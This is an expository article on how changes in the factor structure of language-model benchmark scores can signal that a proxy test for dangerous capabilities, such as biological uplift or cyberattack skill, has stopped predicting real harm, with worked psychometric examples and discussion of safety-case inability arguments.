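# Changes in the factor structure of language-model benchmark scores as a sign that a proxy for dangerous capability has failed

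## Proxy tests for dangerous capabilities and the factors behind benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored in an agreed way, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Researchers have tested language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on many benchmarks, covering everything from school mathematics and graduate physics to legal contracts and software repair. The scores tend to rise and fall together, so a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at law too. Statisticians describe this pattern with factors, which are unobserved variables inferred from how the scores vary together. A few factors account for most of the differences between language models' scores. The factor structure is the pattern of which benchmarks depend on which factors, and how strongly.

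Developers rely on this regularity, often without saying so, when they judge whether a model is dangerous. They cannot safely measure some capabilities directly, so they give the model a test that is easier to run, called a proxy, and infer the dangerous capability from the score. This inference works only while the proxy score and the dangerous capability depend on the same factors. A change in factor structure from one generation of models to the next could therefore be an early sign that a proxy has stopped working.

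### From a low score to a claim of safety

Testing directly whether a model helps people make a biological weapon would require letting people try. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object to this on ethical and security grounds, and add that a large trial with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyse, while new models appear from week to week. They also find the published trials too small, including one on acquiring an infectious virus that had eight people in each condition.

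A harm-relevant task is a more realistic and more expensive measure of a dangerous capability than a proxy test, though it stops short of real harm. Examples are a trial in which novices carry out laboratory procedures with a model's help, or an attack on a simulated company network. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction. Every model it covers goes through "scalable evaluations", which are automated proxy tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate a dangerous level of capability. If no score crosses its threshold, the company's Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model lacks the capability without further testing. The group can also ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in a biology laboratory, to check the automated results.

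Such a decision relies on an inability argument: the model is safe because it lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives one for cyberattacks. It starts from the easiest route to serious harm, in which a model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. A model that cannot do this presumably cannot enable harder attacks either. The evaluators then choose proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They set a threshold by estimating how non-experts and apprentices would do on the same puzzles with only internet search. Finally, they test the model with the best prompts, tools and extra training they can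 devise, and show that it stays below the threshold.

The safety argument depends mostly on the choice of puzzles. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the dangerous capability, but they count the tasks as adequate only if failure on them implies that the attack is of no concern. These standards differ because a correlation can hold across fifty past models even if a fifty-first fails the puzzles and succeeds at the attack. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds the condition that the inability must last while the model learns or developers modify it after release.

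According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. Yet the company also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because later tools and techniques may draw out more. A lower bound is poorly suited to ruling out a capability, so OpenAI adds safety margins and sometimes treats a model as over the threshold when the company could not show that it was below.

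Inability arguments also stop working as models become more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on them and that later ones, for more capable systems, could not. This happened at OpenAI for cybersecurity in 2026. In August, the company could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached "Critical", the highest level in its framework, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging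 Face breach* (2026). For weaker models, and for other kinds of harm, a low proxy score can still be enough for an inability argument.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to put the inference into numbers. They measure danger as uplift, *U*, which is how well people do at a harmful task with a model's help divided by how well they do without it. They would then fit a regression on older models:

*U* ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

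Here each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a change in that score. For a new minor version of a model, the evaluator would put its benchmark scores into the formula and reserve human trials for spot checks and alarming forecasts. The coefficients come from old models, so they predict a new model's uplift correctly only if the proxy and the harm-relevant task still depend on the same factors in the same way. Every proxy relies on this assumption. Psychometricians, who study mental tests in people, call the part of it that concerns the test "measurement invariance".

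Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a low bar for a valid proxy. In their main text, they give the example of a proxy that explains a quarter of the variance in performance on similar tasks. In their appendix, they recommend a correlation of at least 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6 percent of the variance.

### Principal component analysis

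To examine the premise, an analyst starts with a table that has one row for each model and one column for each benchmark. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built one with 60 models and 44 benchmarks in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. A fictitious table of five models and three benchmarks shows the arithmetic. The three columns on the right are results of the analysis.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Coding | Score on first component | Coding score it predicts | Coding residual |
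|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 50 | −1.24 | 40.2 | +9.8 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 30 | −2.03 | 33.9 | −3.9 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 | 40 | 0.02 | 50.2 | −10.2 |
| 4 | 60 | 50 | 60 | 0.81 | 56.4 | +3.6 |
| 5 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 2.45 | 69.4 | +0.6 |

Principal component analysis starts by standardising the scores, so that easy and hard benchmarks count equally. The analyst subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. In this table every column has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 14.1, so a score of 70 becomes 1.41. The analyst then calculates the correlations between columns, which are 0.8 between knowledge and mathematics, and 0.7 between coding and each of the others.

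The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the standardised scores that has the largest variance across the models, with the squares of the weights adding up to one. This sum is the first principal component. Its weights are 0.59 for knowledge, 0.59 for mathematics and 0.56 for coding, and its variance is 2.47. (The weights are an eigenvector of the correlation table, and the variance is its eigenvalue.) Three standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 3, so the first component explains 82 percent of it. The second component is the sum with the largest variance among those uncorrelated with the first. It gives coding the opposite sign to the other two benchmarks and explains 11 percent, which leaves 7 percent for the third.

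A benchmark's loading on a component is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, measured here by the correlation between the two. Knowledge and mathematics each load on the first component at 0.92, and coding loads at 0.88. When nearly all benchmarks load positively on one component, as they do here, researchers call that component a general factor. Real tables look much like this one. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), which presents a method of forecasting performance, reports that one component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance across 77 models.

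The residual is the part of a score that the factors do not predict. Model 3 is almost exactly average on the first component, which predicts a coding score of about 50, but it scores 40. In one model, a ten-point gap could be due to chance, an answer format that the model handles poorly, or a real weakness at programming. The same gap in every model of a new generation would be harder to explain by chance.

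### Factor analysis

Principal components have a defect for this purpose. They soak up all the variance in the table, including whatever is peculiar to a single test. Factor analysis keeps the two apart. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, gives the basic equation:

*x* = *Lf* + *e*

The list *x* holds one model's scores, *f* its level on each factor, *L* the loadings, and *e* the error specific to each benchmark. Kearns shows that principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with *e* set to zero. Keeping only the first few components leaves a residual, but the method does not treat it as noise specific to each benchmark.

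The difference can be calculated in the five-model example. With a single factor, the correlation between any two benchmarks must equal the product of their loadings, and only one set of positive loadings satisfies this for all three pairs.

| Benchmark | Loading in principal component analysis | Loading in factor analysis | Variance peculiar to the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.92 | 0.89 | 20% |
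| Mathematics | 0.92 | 0.89 | 20% |
| Coding | 0.88 | 0.78 | 39% |

Coding drops the most because it has the most variance of its own. The last column matters a good deal for a proxy, because if 39 percent of the differences between models on a test come from something the test shares with no other benchmark, a low score may be weak evidence about anything outside the test.

Maimon and colleagues chose factor analysis over principal components for this reason, and kept eight factors. Some tests that look alike had their strongest loadings on different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering benchmarks, but GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, loaded most strongly on the factor for graduate-level reasoning, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, on the factor for comprehension of long documents. A resemblance between a proxy and a dangerous task is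 therefore poor evidence that the two depend on the same abilities.

Their method also profiles a new model from its scores, using loadings estimated on the 60 old ones. This assumes that the loadings still hold for the new model, which a safety evaluator would want to check. Comparing loadings between generations is also difficult because the analyst can rotate the factors, for example replacing "general ability" and "coding against the rest" with "text" and "code", without changing the fit to the data. Two analyses can therefore report different loadings for the same structure, so a fair comparison has to align the factors first.

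Kearns raises a more basic worry. Factor analysis was developed on samples of people from a fairly stable population, but the population of models changes quickly, and developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests. The next model is therefore not a random draw from the population of models used to estimate the loadings.

### How many factors to keep

Any table of scores yields as many components as it has benchmarks, provided there are enough models, so researchers have to decide which components are meaningful. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, together with a target of 85 percent of the variance. The rule is based on the idea that a factor should explain more variance than a single benchmark. But unrelated columns of numbers correlate slightly by chance, which is enough to push some eigenvalues above 1.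 In a table of pure noise with 60 rows and 44 columns, more than a dozen eigenvalues exceed 1 and the largest is above 3.

Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, uses this noise as a baseline for deciding how many factors to keep. The analyst generates hundreds or thousands of random tables of the same size as the real one, often by shuffling each column of the real table so that scores no longer belong to the right models, and computes the eigenvalues of each. The analyst then compares the largest real eigenvalue with the largest random ones, the second with the second, and so on, until a real eigenvalue does not exceed, say, 95 percent of its random counterparts. The analyst keeps only the factors before that one.

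It is uncertain whether all eight of Maimon and colleagues' factors would pass. The problem is worse for small tables. With only five models, correlations of around 0.5 often occur by chance, so the first eigenvalue of 2.47 in the example above is weaker evidence than it looks. Anyone who reports a new factor in the latest models has the same problem, because there are usually few of them.

### Item response theory and saturation

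In the equations so far, a score rises in a straight line with ability. Real scores cannot, since they stop at 100 percent. Item response theory, a method that places the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of tests on one scale, replaces the line with an S-shaped curve. In the version that Kearns uses, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−*a*(θ − *b*)])

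The difficulty *b* shifts the curve sideways. The discrimination *a* sets how steep it is, and therefore how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. The guessing rate *c* is the probability that a model with no ability answers correctly by luck, which is 0.25 on a question with four options.

A question may call on more than one ability. With two, the formula becomes

*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + exp[−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)])

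where *a*₁ and *a*₂ do the work of loadings and *d* again stands for difficulty. Because the terms add up, plenty of one ability can make up for a shortage of the other. A model might pass a written biology test on recall alone, while an experiment at the bench could demand both recall and skill at working out what went wrong.

The curve also explains why benchmarks saturate as models improve. On a question with *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and four options, moving from ability 0 to ability 2 raises a model's chance of success from 63 to 91 percent, while moving from 4 to 6 adds only about one percentage point. A benchmark made up of such questions is saturated when the best models all score near the maximum and it no longer separates them. Most of the remaining differences among these models are noise, so the benchmark's loading falls even though the models draw on the same abilities as before. The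 loading also falls whenever the models being compared are close together in ability, an effect called range restriction. A lower loading in a new generation of models can therefore be an artefact of the test or of the sample.

### Changes that could break the premise

Several ordinary changes in how developers build models could also cause a real break in the link between the proxy and the dangerous capability. Training on material that resembles the test raises the proxy score but may not change the dangerous capability. Training a model to reason at length before it answers can shift the balance between abilities. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning unlock new capabilities with less training than before. Kearns recounts that the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a large public ranking of open models, closed in March 2025 because its six benchmarks did not assess the reasoning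 and agentic abilities that were improving. Goemans and colleagues note that a web browser, or software that lets a model work in steps and run programs, can improve performance dramatically. A proxy made of written questions would miss that improvement. Developers can also remove hazardous texts from the training data, which should lower the score on a test of hazardous knowledge, perhaps without reducing the model's ability to look up the same facts or rescue a failing experiment. Tools and data removal are more worrying for an inability argument than the other changes, because the score can stay low while the danger grows.

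## How a proxy can lose its link to harm: a worked example

Suppose an evaluator uses a multiple-choice biology quiz as a proxy for a laboratory task in which novices try to grow a virus with a model's help. The quiz takes minutes and the laboratory task takes months, so only some older models have results on both. The numbers below are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any proxy.

The evaluator standardises both scores across the older models, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The quiz loads 0.9 on the general factor, and the laboratory task loads 0.8. If *g* is a model's level on the general factor, then

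quiz = 0.9*g* + *e*₁

task = 0.8*g* + *e*₂

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are whatever is peculiar to each test. Only the general factor connects the two scores, so their correlation is the product of the loadings, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in the task that the quiz explains, which is 52 percent.

With standardised scores, the best straight-line prediction of the task score is 0.72 times the quiz score, so a model that scores −1 on the quiz should score about −0.72 on the task. The prediction errors have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.72²) = 0.69. Suppose that novices succeed often enough to be dangerous once a model's task score reaches +1. If the errors are normally distributed, a model with a quiz score of −1 has a 0.7 percent chance of reaching that threshold. An evaluator might reasonably base an inability argument on this.

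Then a new generation of models is released. To isolate each change below, we assume that the new models have the same average and spread of general ability as the old ones. Real generations rarely do, which causes separate problems.

### A changed loading

In the new generation, the quiz loads only 0.5 on the general factor. This could happen if some developers train their models on questions much like the quiz's, while others remove biology texts from the training data. Quiz scores would then depend more on the developer's choices and less on ability. The correlation with the laboratory task falls to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the quiz explains 16 percent of the variance. This correlation is still well above the minimum of 0.25 that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend for a valid proxy.

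An evaluator who keeps the old formula still predicts an ability of −0.72 for a model with a quiz score of −1. Such models now average −0.40, because a low quiz score is weaker evidence of low ability than it was. Models with a quiz score of +1 now average 0.40 instead of 0.72. The old formula therefore overrates models that do well on the quiz and underrates models that do badly, which are the ones inability arguments are about. The chance that a model with a quiz score of −1 reaches the dangerous level has risen from 0.7 percent to 6 percent.

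### A new factor

The link can also weaken without any change in the quiz, if models begin to differ in agentic ability, meaning skill at working through a long task, using tools and recovering from mistakes. Hardly any older model had this skill, so it could not explain differences in their scores. In the new generation, the laboratory task loads 0.5 on the general factor and 0.7 on a separate, uncorrelated agentic factor. The quiz still loads 0.9 on the general factor and zero on the agentic factor, so its correlation with the task falls to 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and it explains about 20 percent of the variance in task scores.

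New models with a quiz score of −1 average −0.45 on the task, but their task scores vary widely. A model with that quiz score and average agentic ability should score about −0.45. A model with the same quiz score but agentic ability two standard deviations above average should score about −0.45 + 0.7 × 2 = +0.95, which is almost at the dangerous level, and the quiz cannot distinguish it from the first model.

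### A shift in level

Finally, suppose that the loadings stay the same, but one new model family scores one standard deviation higher on the laboratory task at every quiz score, perhaps because its developer gave all of its models the same good search tool. For this family, a quiz score of −1 predicts a laboratory score of +0.28 instead of −0.72, and the chance of reaching the dangerous level is 15 percent.

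Within the family, the correlation between quiz and task is still 0.72, so an evaluator who checked the proxy by calculating it would find nothing wrong. Pooling the family with an equal number of older models would make the problem only slightly easier to detect, since the correlation in the mixed group is 0.64.

The table compares the three changes. The last row adds an easy-to-run mathematics benchmark that loads 0.7 on the general factor. The figures for the shift in level cover only the new family.

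| | Older models | Changed loading | New factor | Shift in level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between quiz and task | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Variance in the task that the quiz explains | 52% | 16% | 20% | 52% |
| Average task score when the quiz score is −1 | −0.72 | −0.40 | −0.45 | +0.28 |
| Chance that such a model reaches +1 on the task | 0.7% | 6% | 5% | 15% |
| Correlation between quiz and mathematics benchmark | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

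The changed loading lowers the quiz's correlation with mathematics, so an evaluator could notice it from cheap benchmarks alone. The new factor and the shift in level do not affect the quiz's correlation with any cheap benchmark, because the change is in the laboratory task. An evaluator can see them only if some of the new models have laboratory results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, makes a similar point about benchmarks of paid professional work: if a set of benchmarks does not yet represent an ability, validating a test of that ability requires some measurement from outside the set.

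There is an exception when the shift comes from the quiz, because an evaluator could notice it without a laboratory. If a developer removes hazardous biology from the training data, quiz scores may drop while laboratory performance stays the same. A drop of 1.4 standard deviations on the quiz would raise the task score at a given quiz score by one standard deviation, as in the example. But the quiz score would also be unusually low compared with the model family's other benchmark scores.

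Prediction errors undermine an inability argument only when new models do better on the laboratory task than the quiz predicts, because the evaluator may then clear a dangerous model. If new models do worse than predicted, the evaluator has been too cautious and may hold back a harmless one. The evaluator therefore needs to know whether models with low quiz scores do better than predicted on the task, and a general measure of fit may not show this. If the shift in the example had been downwards, the old formula would have been just as wrong, but the inability argument would have been safer.

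### Measurement invariance

Psychometricians have studied these problems for decades, mostly because they wanted to know whether a test works the same way for men and women or for speakers of different languages. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, apply their main concept, measurement invariance, to language models. They use a definition from 1993 by the psychometrician William Meredith. A test score *X* is invariant if

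*F*(*X* | *ξ*, group) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

where *ξ* is the level on the factor and *F* is the distribution of scores. In other words, once the level on the factor is known, the group makes no further difference to the score. With one factor and a straight-line relationship, the score is

*X* = *α* + *λξ* + *ε*

where *λ* is the loading, *ε* is noise and *α* is the intercept. As *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, an evaluation of a depression questionnaire, explains, the intercept is the score to expect from someone who is average on the factor.

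Analysts usually test for invariance at three increasingly strict levels, each corresponding to one of the changes in the example.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | Change that breaks it | Test across model generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The factors, and which tests measure them | New factor | Parallel analysis in each generation |
| Metric | The loadings | Changed loading | Congruence of loadings |
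| Scalar | The intercepts | Shift in level | Prediction errors on models held out by date |

According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data on personal values, metric invariance is enough to compare how strongly variables are related in different groups, but it does not establish that the groups are on the same scale. A safety threshold on a proxy requires the same scale, because a given quiz score must mean the same level of danger in a new model as in an old one. So the evaluator needs scalar invariance for both the quiz and the laboratory task.

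Sühr and colleagues doubt that invariance between language models can be assumed. Their example is MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal texts would raise a model's average score, but it would be absurd to conclude that its general intelligence had risen. Models with different amounts of such training can therefore have the same score for different reasons.

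### Congruence of loadings

To find a changed loading, an analyst estimates the loadings separately in each generation and compares them. The usual measure is the congruence coefficient:

*φ* = Σ*xᵢyᵢ* / √(Σ*xᵢ*² · Σ*yᵢ*²)

Here *xᵢ* is the loading of benchmark *i* among the older models and *yᵢ* is its loading among the newer ones. The coefficient is 1 when the two lists of loadings are proportional. Psychologists often treat values above 0.95 as a sign that the factors are the same.

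For this purpose, that standard is much too lenient. Suppose the quiz and four other cheap benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. If the quiz's loading falls to 0.5 and the others stay the same, the coefficient is 0.98, so the analyst would conclude that nothing had changed. Comparing the original list with itself in reverse order also gives 0.98. The loadings on a general factor are all positive and usually of similar size, so almost any two lists of them give a high coefficient.

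*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compares language models' answers to workplace questionnaires with people's answers, shows that a congruence coefficient can be high largely by chance. On a questionnaire about engagement at work, the average coefficient was 0.859, but the average expected by chance was 0.764. Ten models had coefficients within the range expected by chance, including one at 0.856. An evaluator should therefore compare the coefficient with a baseline from shuffled loadings, and should also check how the quiz's own loading has changed, because the safety argument depends on it.

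### Parallel analysis in each generation

To look for a new factor, the analyst can run parallel analysis on each generation separately and check whether the newer one supports an extra factor. This requires more than one harm-relevant task. If the table had only one laboratory task, factor analysis would treat the variance due to agentic ability as specific to that task. The task's loading on the general factor would seem to fall from 0.8 to 0.5, and the share of its variance unexplained by that factor would rise from 36 to 75 percent.

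Suppose instead that the table has three such tasks, along with three cheap benchmarks that each load 0.9 on the general factor. The second eigenvalue then rises from 0.36 in the old generation to 1.20 in the new one. This is a large change, but parallel analysis could easily miss it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies principal component analysis to models released between 2019 and 2025. For a table of nine models and six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.92 for parallel analysis to retain the second component.

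Zhu had a much larger table, with 96 model configurations and twelve benchmarks, and ran into the same difficulty. The second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the cutoff of 1.57, so parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu then tried to predict each benchmark's scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the four benchmarks of professional work better than a simple average of the other scores, reducing the mean squared error by 0.037 on standardised scores, with a 95 percent interval from 0.019 to 0.055. The improvement is small, and it reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods were less accurate overall. Still, it suggests that a set of benchmarks can contain useful structure that parallel analysis does not detect. If parallel analysis finds no new factor in a small table, that is weak evidence that there is none.

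### Prediction errors on later models

The most direct test is to check the predictions. The evaluator fits the formula to models released before a certain date, applies it to later models that have laboratory results, and subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. Splitting the models by date is important because a random split would include some of the new models in the fit, and the formula would then already be partly adjusted to the change the evaluator is looking for.

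The errors for older models average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.69. After the shift in level, they average +1 with the same standard deviation. The other two changes leave the average at 0 but increase the standard deviation, to 0.97 for the changed loading and 0.93 for the new factor. To tell those two apart, the evaluator can compare the errors with scores on agentic benchmarks. The errors correlate at 0.75 with agentic ability if there is a new factor, and at zero if only the quiz's loading has changed.

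These tests need very different numbers of models. One model that beats its prediction by a standard deviation is weak evidence of a shift, because about one in thirteen older models did at least as well by chance. With four models from the new family, the evaluator has about an 80 percent chance of detecting the shift at the usual 5 percent significance level, provided that the old formula is accurate. Detecting a fall in the correlation from 0.72 to 0.40 equally reliably would take about 70 independent models with laboratory results in each generation, which is more than any developer is likely to test. A few trials on new models could detect a large shift in level, the most dangerous of the three changes in the example, but would probably miss a changed loading.

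### Differential item functioning

So far the example has treated the quiz as a single score. But a group of models may also do better or worse on particular questions than other models of the same ability. This is called differential item functioning. *The latent structure of depressive symptoms*, a study of patients with psychotic illness, notes that a lack of scalar invariance is a sign of it.

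To test for it, an analyst first needs questions that work the same way in both groups. These questions, called anchor items, put the two groups on a common scale. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, used the method on translated benchmarks with about a hundred language models. Their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. They then checked whether each remaining question became unusually easy or hard in translation.

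Dhar and colleagues found that the difficulty of mathematics problems was much more stable across eleven languages than their discrimination, which is item response theory's equivalent of a factor loading. On a scale where 1 means the questions rank in the same order in every language, difficulty scored 0.53 and discrimination 0.19. If model generations differ in the way languages do, which nobody has established, loadings would be a less reliable part of a proxy than difficulty.

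Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for differences between model families, which is closer to the present problem. They estimated how much easier or harder each question was for each family (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi) than the models' abilities would predict. They then rescored the models on the half of each benchmark where these differences were smallest. The overall rankings hardly changed, and only 2.5 to 4.2 percent of comparisons between models from different families reversed. But among pairs that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 percent reversed on four of the five benchmarks, which was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with equally many randomly chosen questions. On the fifth benchmark, the rate was no higher than with random questions.

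This matters for a safety threshold when a model scores close to it. A model well below the threshold would probably stay below it with different questions, but one that is a point below might not. Zheng and Yang found no model family that consistently benefited, so an evaluator cannot fix the problem by adjusting one developer's scores by a fixed number of points.

These studies concern ordinary capabilities, and published work on dangerous ones is scarce. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) called the detection of differential item functioning across model families "still nascent". *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models. HarmBench measures whether models refuse such requests, not whether they could carry them out. The paper used only simple screening tests because it could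 not establish that so few models were enough for separate estimates in each group. As of December 2026, no known study had tested measurement invariance across model generations using data that included a harm-relevant task. The evidence that proxies keep measuring the same thing from one generation to the next is therefore indirect.

### False alarms

Loadings and correlations can also change when the link between proxy and danger is intact. The most common reason is range restriction. Suppose the spread of general ability among the new models is a third of what it was. Quiz scores still rise by as many points as before for each step up in ability, but noise now accounts for more of the differences between models' scores. The quiz's correlation with the general factor falls from 0.9 to 0.57, the laboratory task's falls from 0.8 to 0.41, and the correlation between quiz and task falls from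 0.72 to 0.23. That is lower than the 0.40 found when the quiz's loading changed and the proxy really did fail.

Psychologists know the problem from university admissions, because only the applicants who were admitted have grades to compare with their entrance tests. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the standard correction, which comes from the psychologist Robert Thorndike:

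*ρ* = (*S*/*s*)*r* / √(1 + *r*²(*S*²/*s*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation in the restricted group, *ρ* is the corrected correlation, and *s* and *S* are the standard deviations of ability in the restricted and full groups. With *r* = 0.57 and *S*/*s* = 3, the formula recovers 0.90. It assumes a linear relationship with equal scatter throughout. It also requires the spread of ability, which the analyst has to estimate from other benchmarks in the case of language models.

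The same effect can hide a real failure. If the new models are three times as spread out as the old ones, a quiz whose loading has fallen to 0.5 will seem to have a loading of 0.87. An evaluator who sees stable correlations should check the spread of ability before concluding that the proxy still works.

Saturation can cause false alarms too. Krakauer suggests a simple check for saturation, which is to calculate the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores among models released at about the same time. When the standard deviation approaches zero, the benchmark can no longer contribute to a factor analysis. Harm-relevant tasks often have the opposite problem of being too hard. If every older model fails the laboratory task completely, its scores have no variance either, so the evaluator has no correlation to base a prediction on.

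Tables of benchmark results are full of gaps, and the way an evaluator fills them can distort correlations. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, fewer than half of the cells have a score. Pfaffel and colleagues explain that filling gaps with the average score weakens correlations, while filling them with predictions from a regression strengthens them. If half of the older models in the example had no laboratory result, the first method would lower the correlation from 0.72 to 0.51 and the second would raise it to 0.83. Regression is also risky because, if the formula from the older models supplies the newer models' missing laboratory scores, those scores will agree with the quiz whatever the newer models can do. Pfaffel and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and so preserves the uncertainty. But it still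 relies on the existing results to estimate the missing ones.

A table that covers several years also makes the benchmarks look more closely related, because it contains early models that are bad at everything and late models that are good at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from five benchmarks, the share of variance that the first component explained fell from 90 to 77 percent. Comparing a six-year table with a six-month one could therefore make the general factor appear to have weakened.

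Even the decision about what counts as a model has a large effect. Many models can run at several levels of reasoning effort, and Zhu's main analysis counts each setting as a separate model. When each underlying model had only one row, the first factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 percent. In Krakauer's data, adding a single model, DeepSeek V3, rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees in an analysis of five benchmarks. When the science benchmark GPQA was left out, no new model rotated it by more than 0.6 degrees.

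Some scales change by design when the set of tested models changes. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, includes a scale of hazardous knowledge based on item response theory. The scale estimates each question's difficulty from the share of tested models that answer it correctly, and sets the average ability of those models to zero. Adding several strong models and recalibrating would therefore lower the other models' scores, even though their knowledge hasn't changed, so *FUSE* warns against directly comparing scores from different versions of its question bank.

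Finally, the correlation can change a lot by chance when the sample is small. With ten models, the 95 percent confidence interval around an estimated correlation of 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.93. The problem is worse when the models are related, because ten versions of one model provide much less information than ten models trained independently by different developers. Sühr and colleagues note that the Open LLM Leaderboard had about 4,500 models, but many of them derived from very few original ones.

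### Factors and the population of models

A more basic objection is that factors describe differences within a population of models and may reveal little about what any one model can do. The ADeLe Team, a group of researchers that promotes a different approach to evaluation, argues that a capability nearly all models of a generation share, or nearly all lack, cannot explain why some score higher than others, so factor analysis will not find it. Earlier studies found one, two or three factors in language models, and the group attributes this disagreement mainly to differences in the models and to narrow sets of benchmarks. Kearns raises the related concern that the factors researchers extract are often proxies for model size.

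The objection is serious for safety. If every new model became better at laboratory work by the same amount, the correlations, the loadings and the number of factors would stay the same, while every model became more dangerous. A factor analysis of the new generation would not show this, even if it included the laboratory task. Detecting the change would require comparing the new models' scores with those of older models.

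One can reply that a proxy also relies on differences between models. An evaluator uses it to predict a new model's danger from how older models differed. For this purpose a factor only has to predict well, which it often does, even if it doesn't correspond to any mechanism inside a model. In Zhu's data, a simple average of the other benchmarks explained 77 percent of the variance in the four benchmarks of professional work. Some of that predictive power comes from comparing models released at different times, but it is still useful to an evaluator who wants to know whether a new model resembles last year's.

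This reply works for a new model that differs from older ones in familiar ways, but not for the first model to gain a capability that all the others lacked, because the older models provide no information about what that capability adds. The ADeLe Team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, rates how much of each a task demands, and measures each model's level on each ability. This method does not depend on a population of models, but someone must still recognise what a harmful task demands and have a reliable way to measure it. For the first model with a new dangerous capability, the surest evidence would come from testing it on the harm-relevant task.

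## Observational scaling laws in 2024, and whether their main factor is model size

Showing that the factor structure has changed requires an earlier structure to compare with. For language models, the obvious baseline is a group of studies from 2023 and 2024, which covered models released before developers began training them to reason at length. In these studies, models with more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) score higher on the factors. Researchers disagree on whether the main factor is an ability or only a stand-in for parameter count.

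### The first factor studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models, ranging from 0.41 to 530 billion parameters, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad collection of benchmarks. Three factors accounted for 82 percent of the variance in scores: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting the next word of a text). All three rose with the logarithm of model size, comprehension most strongly (correlation 0.70). The three-factor solution fitted the data poorly, which is normal with so few language models, but a Bayesian analysis better suited to small samples found much the same factors.

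Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, strongly influence the reasoning factor. They scored 3.58 and 3.11 on it, where the standard deviation is about 1, and the next-highest model scored 1.04. The original GPT-3, with the same 175 billion parameters, scored −0.02, so the gap must come from how OpenAI trained the models. Across the whole sample, instruction training was associated with higher reasoning scores and lower language-modelling scores.

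Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample. They collected results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The 12 tests did not fit the expected structure of four abilities known from research on human intelligence. A general factor explained 65.6 percent of the variance, alongside a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, and most of the improvement came below 10 billion parameters.

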